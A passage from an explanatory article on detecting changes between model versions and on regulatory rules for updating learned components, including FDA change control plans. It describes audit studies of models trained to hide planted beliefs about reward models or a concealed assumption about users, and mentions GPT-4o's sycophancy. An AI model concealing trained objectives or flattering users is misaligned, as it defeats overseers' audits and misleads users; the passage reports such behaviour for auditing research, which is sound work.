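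After the edits, scores on a standard benchmark of personality and values moved by an average of only about 0.015 across the 135 categories. The model is asked whether it would say a given statement, and the benchmark compares the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" as the next word. It does not measure anything after the first word, which is where the new model's answers differed.

The pipeline also found that the edited model was more likely to justify deception, but the AUC for one such hypothesis was only 0.58. That is enough reason to run a targeted test, but it does not prove that a dangerous change occurred.

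On prompts unrelated to Harry Potter, the unlearned model left blanks in unfinished sentences, gave vague answers and made more factual errors. An engineer who had used only the statements about personality would have found no side effects.

An accepted hypothesis helps to tell the two models apart, but some of its details may be wrong. Which hypotheses pass also depends on the model that rates the answers. For the edited model, an average of 29 hypotheses per prompt collection passed with the main rater, 14 with a Gemini model and 17 with GPT-5 nano.

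### Changes that don't appear in the answers

*Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) uses 1,000 prompts from real chatbot users to compare two methods that also rely only on the models' answers. One method asks a language model to list the differences between each pair of answers, then groups similar differences. The other passes the answers through a third model and finds which of its internal features respond more often to one version's answers.

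Both methods found undocumented differences between two versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. A manual check confirmed that 13.9% of the preview version's answers contained tables, compared with 0.7% of the stable version's. But both methods missed a change that researchers had planted in another model, Gemma 2 9B, by training it to assume that the user is a woman. The model never stated this assumption in its answers to the 1,000 prompts, so no comparison of those answers could have found it.

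Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, look beneath the answers, at the score (logit) that a model gives every possible next token before choosing one. For each token v in a given context, they calculate:

Δ(v) = new model's score for v − old model's score for v

One method compares a model's token scores before and after fine-tuning at the first 30 positions of 1,000 ordinary web texts. It records the 100 tokens whose scores rose most at each position and counts how often each token appears in these lists. A model fine-tuned on cake recipes may give "cake" a higher score even in a text about something else, without ever writing the word.

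The hardest test used a version of Llama 3.3 70B with 52 planted false beliefs about reward models, which score answers during training. One belief was that reward models prefer recipes containing chocolate. The model had then been trained to hide these beliefs. A single pass found tokens related to at least a third of them, including "chocolate" and "Kotlin", a programming language. Spanish or multilingual texts exposed another belief, about color words in Spanish answers.

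The first pass therefore missed up to two thirds of the beliefs. The researchers also had the list of beliefs to match against the tokens. An engineer without that list would see "chocolate" and still have to question the model to find out what had changed.

### Comparing internal signals

Narrow fine-tuning also leaves traces in a model's activations. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) ran the old and new models on 10,000 random web texts and recorded the middle-layer activations for the first five tokens of each text. They then averaged the differences between the two models. This average is much like the shared shift that Gröger and colleagues measured in adapters. They translated it into related words. When they added it to the model's activations during ordinary chats, the answers began to resemble the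 training data.

On 33 fine-tuned models, an AI agent that received this information and could ask five questions identified the broad training topic in 91% of cases. The best agent without it could ask 50 questions and identified the topic in 39%. Details were harder to identify. The informed agent scored at least 4 out of 5 on 30% of the models, compared with 1% for the other agent.

These models were unrealistically easy to analyze, as the researchers warn. When they mixed the training data with an equal amount of unrelated text, no agent averaged more than 2 out of 5. Broad chat training left few or no traces. Kocher and colleagues' method found more relevant tokens at every mixture they tried, up to two parts unrelated text to one part training data.

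A crosscoder gives a more detailed comparison. It is a small additional network that learns one dictionary of features for both models, where a feature is a direction in the activations that often corresponds to a topic or behavior. For each text, the crosscoder selects a few features and uses them to reconstruct both models' activations. Each feature has a vector for the old model and one for the new model, and their lengths show which model uses it more:

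R = ‖d_new‖ / (‖d_old‖ + ‖d_new‖)

If the lengths are 0.2 for the old model and 1.8 for the new one, R is 0.9 and the feature belongs almost entirely to the new model. An R of 0.5 means both models use it equally.

Ordinary crosscoders tend to overlook small changes because features common to both models explain most of the activations. In *Delta-Crosscoder*, Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026) reserve part of the dictionary for features that must predict the difference between the two models. They tested this on 10 narrowly fine-tuned models with 1 to 9 billion weights. For each model, they strengthened or weakened the three features that looked most specific to the fine-tuned version to see whether the trained behavior changed. In each of the 10 models, at least one of these features controlled or revealed the behavior, while earlier crosscoder designs succeeded on at most 6.

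This figure measures misses, although Kassem and colleagues call it a false-positive rate of 0%. In most of the models, only the highest-ranked of the three features had any effect. To check for false alarms, the researchers compared two identical copies of a model, and every R value in the reserved part of the dictionary stayed within 0.01 of 0.5.

Crosscoders can also compare models with different architectures. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, found an unexpected feature in GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model. The feature controls refusals on copyright grounds, and strengthening it made the model refuse to give a sandwich recipe. But most of the features that seemed exclusive to one model did not reflect a meaningful difference in behavior, and some appeared in only two of three training runs of the crosscoder. Jiralerspong and Bricken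 therefore recommend using the method for screening and then checking the results separately. They suggest that model diffing could have caught GPT-4o's sycophancy before release, but they did not test this.

### Predicting harm from an adapter's weights

An engineer can also inspect an update without running the model. In *Spectral Geometry of LoRA Adapters Encodes Training Objective and Predicts Harmful Compliance*, Paul (2026) trained 38 adapters for Llama 3.2 3B, some on good answers and others to prefer harmful or unhelpful ones. For each layer, Paul multiplied the adapter's two matrices, extracted the strongest directions of the result, and compared their strengths and orientations with those of a typical healthy adapter. Paul then trained a simple classifier to tell healthy adapters from altered ones.

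The classifier separated the two kinds perfectly (AUC 1.00), though the test set contained only 11 adapters. Across 24 adapters, its estimate of how likely an adapter was to have been altered had a rank correlation of 0.72 with how often the adapted model complied with harmful requests. Models with healthy adapters complied with 11.2% of 330 such requests, and models with adapters trained to prefer harmful answers complied with 26.6%.

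The correlation mostly reflects two clusters, because the classifier gave nearly every adapter a probability close to 0 or 1. It also flagged the adapters trained to prefer unhelpful answers, which complied with only 15.3% of the harmful requests. When Paul tried the classifier on adapters made by a different method, the AUC was 0.00, because the classifier rated every one of them as healthier than every adapter trained on reversed preferences. The adapters from the other method made the model produce gibberish, so the failure may be weak evidence about how the classifier would do on methods that work.

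The classifier needs labelled examples of bad adapters and has succeeded only on adapters made in the same way as those examples. It could help an engineer decide which adapters to test first, but it can't describe a change that nobody anticipated.

### What a comparison can miss

A comparison of answers finds only differences that its prompts evoke, and even a behavior that does appear may be too rare to pass the statistical test. Suppose the new model shows it in a share r of its answers and the old model never does. If the rater always recognizes the behavior but scores all other answers at random, then:

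AUC = 0.5 + r / 2

The weakest hypotheses that passed in the unlearning experiment had an AUC of about 0.57, which corresponds to a behavior that appears in 14% of answers. Grouping the prompts helps because a behavior that is rare overall can be common within one group. In a test by Kempf and colleagues, a model trained on risky financial advice gave noticeably more harmful advice on only 3.4% of the prompts. If such answers were spread evenly across the groups, the AUC would be about 0.52.

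Nobody can count the differences that a comparison of two real versions missed. Researchers can count misses if they plant known changes in a model, but planted changes are often stronger and simpler than the side effects of a routine update. A comparison also needs the finished new model, so it comes too late to help plan the update.

A list of differences doesn't show which requirements, if any, have been violated. For example, if the answers contain more tables than before, people reading on a screen may like them, but a program that expects plain text may break. Somebody has to compare each difference with the requirements, and may find that no requirement covers it.

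### Turning a difference into a regression test

Once engineers confirm a difference and decide it is unacceptable, they can write a test for it. For the edited language model, the requirement might be that descriptions of entertainers contain no invented political history. The engineers would write new prompts about entertainers, because the original prompts, like ranked test cases, would give too high a failure rate. They would define what counts as a failure and measure the failure rate of both versions. They would then set a limit, link the test to the requirement, and run it on every later version.

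Researchers developed these methods for language models, but the manufacturer of the pedestrian detector could follow the same steps. It would run the old and new detectors on unlabelled recordings, group the images on which they disagree, and ask people to describe each group. In one group, the new detector might miss people with umbrellas at dusk. The engineers would check this description on images from other recordings.

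The 7% limit on missed pedestrians within 50 meters is an average over all pedestrians, so the detector could meet it and still miss most people with umbrellas. The manufacturer would have to decide whether the limit should also apply to this group alone. If so, by the rule of three, it would need about 43 independent images of them with no misses to support the limit at 95% confidence. The new requirement and its test would then get their own row in the traceability matrix, and the next update would have to pass the test.

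## What do safety rules require when a learned component changes?

A retrained detector that passes all its tests may still need approval before the manufacturer can install it in cars. Safety rules require an impact analysis before a change, then new verification in proportion to the impact found. When a network's weights change, the analysis usually finds that the whole component is affected. Regulators and researchers have therefore looked for ways to avoid a complete reassessment after every update.

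### The duty in the established standards

IEC 61508 and the aviation standard DO-178C both contain this duty, and so does ISO 26262, which covers road vehicles.

Under IEC 61508, a modification begins with an authorized request. Engineers analyze the change's effect on safety, decide whether they need a new hazard analysis, and repeat development from the earliest phase that the change affects. The standard defines four safety integrity levels, and it recommends rechecking affected modules and the whole system more strongly at higher levels.

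ISO 26262 has a similar procedure. The impact analysis must identify the documents, code and other work products that a requested change would affect, and how the change might affect safety. Designated people then accept, reject or postpone the request.

DO-178C also lists analysis of data flow, control flow, timing and traceability as ways to find the affected area, which engineers must verify again. In the braking planner, the timing analysis would add the camera check to that area, which the slice and the matrix both left out.

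Under these rules, the edit to the planner's table requires a short list of tests. Any update to the detector, however small, affects the whole component, so the manufacturer has to verify all of it again, mostly by testing.

Yet updates are unavoidable for a system on public roads. According to the National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), when a new kind of vehicle appears, developers must collect training and verification data for it, retrain the perception system, and change the control system to respond properly. The e-scooter example closely fits this loop.

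### Newer rules for learned components

ISO published ISO/PAS 8800, on AI in road vehicles, in December 2024. It supplements ISO 26262 with guidance on training data, verification, safety arguments and measures during operation. It is a publicly available specification, a provisional document that can later become a full standard.

The EU's aviation safety agency, EASA, issued a concept paper in 2024 that covers only networks that stop learning before approval. In November 2025, EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI and opened them to public comment. SAE International and the European body EUROCAE have been writing a joint process standard for learned components in aircraft, ARP6983, which was still a draft in 2025.

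The EU's AI Act gives impact analysis legal consequences for high-risk AI systems. After a "substantial modification", the provider must repeat the conformity assessment, which checks that the system meets the Act's requirements. A modification is substantial if the provider did not plan it in the initial assessment and it either affects compliance or changes the system's intended purpose. If a system keeps learning after its release, changes that the provider defined and documented in the initial assessment are not substantial modifications.

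To apply this definition to an unplanned update, the provider has to find out whether the update affects compliance. For a retrained network, that means measuring the new version against the requirements, which is much of the work of a new assessment.

These duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment had postponed them to December 2, 2027 for uses such as hiring, and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The Act leaves cars mostly to vehicle legislation, so it would affect the braking system only indirectly.

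### Agreeing on changes in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has the most detailed rules on updating a learned component. A manufacturer normally needs a new authorization for any change that could significantly affect a medical device's safety or effectiveness. Since December 2022, US law has exempted changes that follow a predetermined change control plan, which the FDA reviews together with the device.

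The FDA issued final guidance on predetermined change control plans for AI in December 2024. The current version, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), keeps the same three parts of a plan: a description of the planned modifications, a protocol for making and testing them, and an impact assessment. The details below come from the December 2024 text.

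The description lists each modification and the performance it should achieve. The FDA recommends that it include only a limited number of specific changes that the manufacturer can verify. Suitable changes include retraining on new data to improve accuracy, accepting images from another make of scanner, and improving results for a subgroup of patients. The manufacturer also states how often it expects to update, whether software or people will make the change, and whether all devices will receive the same version.

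The modification protocol has four components:

- **Data management** covers how the manufacturer will collect and label new data, and how it will keep the test data separate from the training data.
- **Retraining** covers which parts of the model may change, by what method, and what triggers the process.
- **Performance evaluation** covers the measures, statistical tests and acceptance criteria.
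- **Update procedures** cover how the new version reaches users, what they are told about it, and how the manufacturer will monitor it.

A traceability table links each planned modification to its methods in all four components, and so to the evidence the manufacturer promises to produce.

The FDA also asks manufacturers to test both the specifications that a modification is meant to change and those it may affect unintentionally. They must compare the new version with both the original device and the most recent version. If the new version fails an acceptance criterion because of the modification, the manufacturer records the failure and does not release the change.

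One of the agency's hypothetical examples is software that raises an alarm when an intensive-care patient becomes unstable. The manufacturer plans to retrain it to reduce false alarms. The retrained version's sensitivity, the share of real emergencies it detects, may be lower than the original's by no more than a fixed margin.

In a hypothetical example, the margin is 2 percentage points and the test set contains 2,000 emergencies. The original version detects 1,800 of them, or 90%. The new version misses 40 of those 1,800 but detects 30 that the original missed, so its total is 1,790, or 89.5%. A one-sided 95% confidence bound puts the true loss at no more than about 1.2 points, so the update passes, even though 40 emergencies in the test set would no longer raise an alarm. The criterion limits only the average loss, and restricting regressions like these would require a separate limit on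 negative flips.

Comparing each update with the original version prevents small losses from accumulating. If each update only had to stay within 2 percentage points of the one before, five updates that each lost 1.5 points could all pass, and sensitivity would fall from 90% to 82.5%. Under a comparison with the original, the second update would fail because the total loss would be 3 points.

### What the impact assessment can cover

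In the plan's third part, the manufacturer assesses the benefits and risks of the modifications and explains how the protocol controls those risks. The assessment compares the unmodified device to the device with each modification, and describes how one modification affects another and their cumulative effect. It also covers the rest of the device, including hardware that the software controls.

The manufacturer writes this assessment before training any of the new versions. It can therefore reason about kinds of harm, such as worse results for a group with little data, but it can't identify the inputs on which a future version will behave differently. Evidence about those inputs comes later, from the protocol's tests.

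Changes can interact, which is a good reason to keep the list of modifications short. Five modifications that the manufacturer can make independently allow 31 combinations, and testing each one alone reveals little about the other 26, as OpenAI found with its GPT-4o update.

### What falls outside the plan

A change stays within the plan only if the plan describes it and the manufacturer follows the protocol. The table shows some of the agency's other hypothetical cases.

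| Device | Change within the plan | Change that needs a new submission |
|---|---|---|
| Skin lesion analysis for clinicians | Run on two more smartphones whose cameras meet the stated specifications | Use images from a heat-sensing camera, or offer the software directly to patients |
| Ventilator settings | Retrain for patients with a particular disorder | Do the same retraining, but judge it against a different reference standard from the one in the protocol |
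| Feeding tube check on X-rays | Detect more misplaced tubes, and accept images from more X-ray machines | Also detect collapsed lungs |

The ventilator case shows that a planned change can fall outside the plan because of how the manufacturer tested it. An unexpected improvement can also fall outside the plan. In another version of the intensive-care example, retraining leaves the false alarm rate and sensitivity unchanged, but the model can now predict instability before it begins. The manufacturer may not advertise this ability under the plan because the plan contains no method for testing predictions.

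A significant change that departs from the plan generally makes it illegal to sell the device until the FDA has authorized the new version. In its clearance letter for Clarius Prostate AI, a neural network that measures the prostate in ultrasound images, the FDA requires a new notification if a departure substantially changes the intended use or could significantly affect safety or effectiveness.

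The authorized plan for ArteraAI Breast has a narrow scope. The software analyzes digital pathology images to estimate the likely course of breast cancer. According to the FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary*, the plan is meant to add support for more FDA-cleared scanners and more file formats. The permitted use of the company's similar product for prostate cancer covers images from a scanner that the FDA authorized with the product or from another cleared scanner that the company has assessed under such a plan.

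Adding a scanner without retraining the network is a comparatively easy change to contain, because the weights stay the same and so do the results for images from the existing scanners. The tests can concentrate on whether the network works equally well on images from the new scanner. The guidance also allows retraining to improve accuracy, but that can change the results for images from the existing scanners.

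### How a requirement change fits

These plans work best when the weights change and the requirements stay the same, because the manufacturer has to know in advance what it will want to improve and how it will measure success. Suppose the manufacturer of the pedestrian detector had written such a plan while it still treated e-scooter riders as pedestrians. The plan might have allowed retraining to reduce missed pedestrians, but it would not have limited how often the detector confused riders with pedestrians, because that confusion was harmless at the time. Adding the 2% limit would mean changing the plan, and the FDA expects most changes to a plan to need a new submission.

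Regulators elsewhere are adopting similar limits. In August 2026, the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF) published *Essential Principles and Content of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2026), which covers only medical device software. Al-Faruque (2026) reports in *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs* that planned changes must stay within the software's original intended use. A revision to the plan will probably need new authorization, although some countries may allow minor revisions without it.

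### Repeating only part of the safety case

A manufacturer could also wait until a change is needed and then reuse as much of the old safety case as possible, as Picardi, Hawkins and colleagues proposed in 2023 in *Transfer Assurance for Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems*. They start from AMLAS, a method for building the safety case of a learned component, which Borg and colleagues followed for SMIRK. Each of the six AMLAS stages (scoping, requirements, data management, model learning, verification and deployment) produces evidence for the safety case.

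When developers first build the component, they examine every assumption in its safety case and design monitors for those that could become false. For a speech recognizer trained on adult voices, a monitor would check whether the speaker is an adult. For a road-sign classifier, a moisture sensor could detect fog that makes the classifier less accurate.

Another example is a classifier that is right 87% of the time and, according to the safety case, encounters the relevant kind of object once every 10 hours. It therefore makes a mistake about once every 77 hours. If the object becomes twice as common, it makes a mistake about every 38 hours, although it is no less accurate. A monitor that counts the classifier's predictions could detect the shift.

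The second stage of the process begins when a monitor triggers it or a developer wants to change the model. Engineers assess how the change affects the safety case and record their reasoning in a change impact report. Picardi and colleagues do not expect software to make this assessment, which relies on human judgment. The engineers may find that a new operating restriction is enough. Otherwise, they choose a retraining method and an assurance method together, so that limited retraining reduces the assurance work.

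In the third stage, developers retrain the model, repeat the affected parts of AMLAS, and update the monitors. With transfer learning, they can freeze many layers and train only the others. Picardi and colleagues suggest that the frozen layers and historic data may then need no new assurance work.

### Do frozen layers need new assurance?

Suppose the detector's frozen layers compute two features of each road user: u for an upright body and w for wheels. The last layer uses u as the pedestrian score and c · w as the e-scooter score, and retraining raises c from 1 to 2. For the man with the umbrella, the frozen layers compute u = 1.0 and w = 0.6, because the umbrella's spokes look a little like a wheel. Before retraining, his pedestrian score is 1.0 and his e-scooter score is 0.6, so the detector reports a pedestrian. Retraining raises his e-scooter score to 1.2, so the detector then reports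 an e-scooter rider.

The frozen layers produce the same two numbers as before. Their inaccuracy about the wheels had no effect with the old last layer but causes an error with the new one. Old test results therefore show only that the frozen features were good enough for the old last layer and the old requirements.

Some evidence can still carry over. The table applies the six stages to the e-scooter change, assuming the manufacturer retrains only the last layer.

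| AMLAS stage | What can carry over | What needs new work |
|---|---|---|
| Scoping | The description of the car and where it operates | The hazard of confusing riders with pedestrians |
| Requirements | The old accuracy limits | The new 2% limit and the reasons for it |
| Data management | Evidence about images that show no riders | New rider images, and old labels that may be wrong under the new rule |
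| Model learning | The training record of the frozen layers | The training of the last layer |
| Verification | Stored outputs of the frozen layers, which save computing time | Every accuracy measurement on every test image |
| Deployment | Timing tests, if the network's structure is unchanged | Monitors for the new assumptions |

The manufacturer saves work mainly by reusing the data and the development record. To skip some of the accuracy measurements as well, it would need separate evidence that the results cannot have become worse, such as a certificate that covers the new weights.

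Freezing the last layers and retraining the early ones would help even less, because the frozen layers would receive inputs that the old evidence doesn't cover.

In 2023, Picardi and colleagues acknowledged that they had no strategy yet for partial assurance of models that developers update in steps. They also had no guidance for choosing between collecting new data, labelling a subclass separately and restricting where the system may operate. Their proposal describes a process engineers could follow but gives no rule for deciding which evidence is still valid.

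### Full re-evaluation or agreed limits

If an authority fully evaluates every significant version, someone outside the company can examine the finished network before anyone relies on it. The evaluation can also address a requirement that nobody foresaw. But full evaluation takes time and repeats work. The FDA received the application for ArteraAI Breast on December 19, 2025 and issued its decision on May 4, 2026, four and a half months later (FDA, 2026). This was a new device, and an update might take less time. During a review, users keep the old version, including errors that the manufacturer already knows how to fix. Manufacturers may also save up several changes for one submission, which makes it harder to find which one caused a regression.

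A predetermined plan moves much of this work to the first review. Al-Faruque reports that the regulators' forum expects patients to receive improvements sooner, but also expects initial submissions to be more complex for both manufacturers and regulators. Differences between countries add work for companies that sell in several of them.

The main risk is that the agreed tests miss a harmful change. The manufacturer keeps the evidence for each update in its own records, and the FDA does not intend to reassess whether updates made under the plan were adequate. A plan written for GPT-4o in early 2025 would probably have set no limit on sycophancy, since OpenAI had no release test for it. A full evaluation could have missed the problem too, but reviewers with the finished model would have had a chance to notice it, as some of OpenAI's expert testers did.

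Few manufacturers use predetermined change control plans (PCCPs) so far. *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports on a research team that identified 794 AI-enabled devices authorized in the US from 2023 to 2025. Only 43 of them, or 5.4%, had a plan. The team checked each plan for a list of modifications, a protocol, an impact assessment and a way to notify users. All four appeared in 72% of the plans, and the other 28% did not report an impact assessment. The team concluded that unidentified barriers were holding manufacturers back.

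A manufacturer could also combine the two approaches if vehicle authorities accepted such plans. The e-scooter update would go through a full evaluation because it introduces a new requirement. The same submission could include a plan for later retraining on new rider images, with the 2% limit, the old limits and a cap on negative flips as acceptance criteria. The manufacturer could then release further improvements without a new submission, as long as each version met all these limits on previously unused images.
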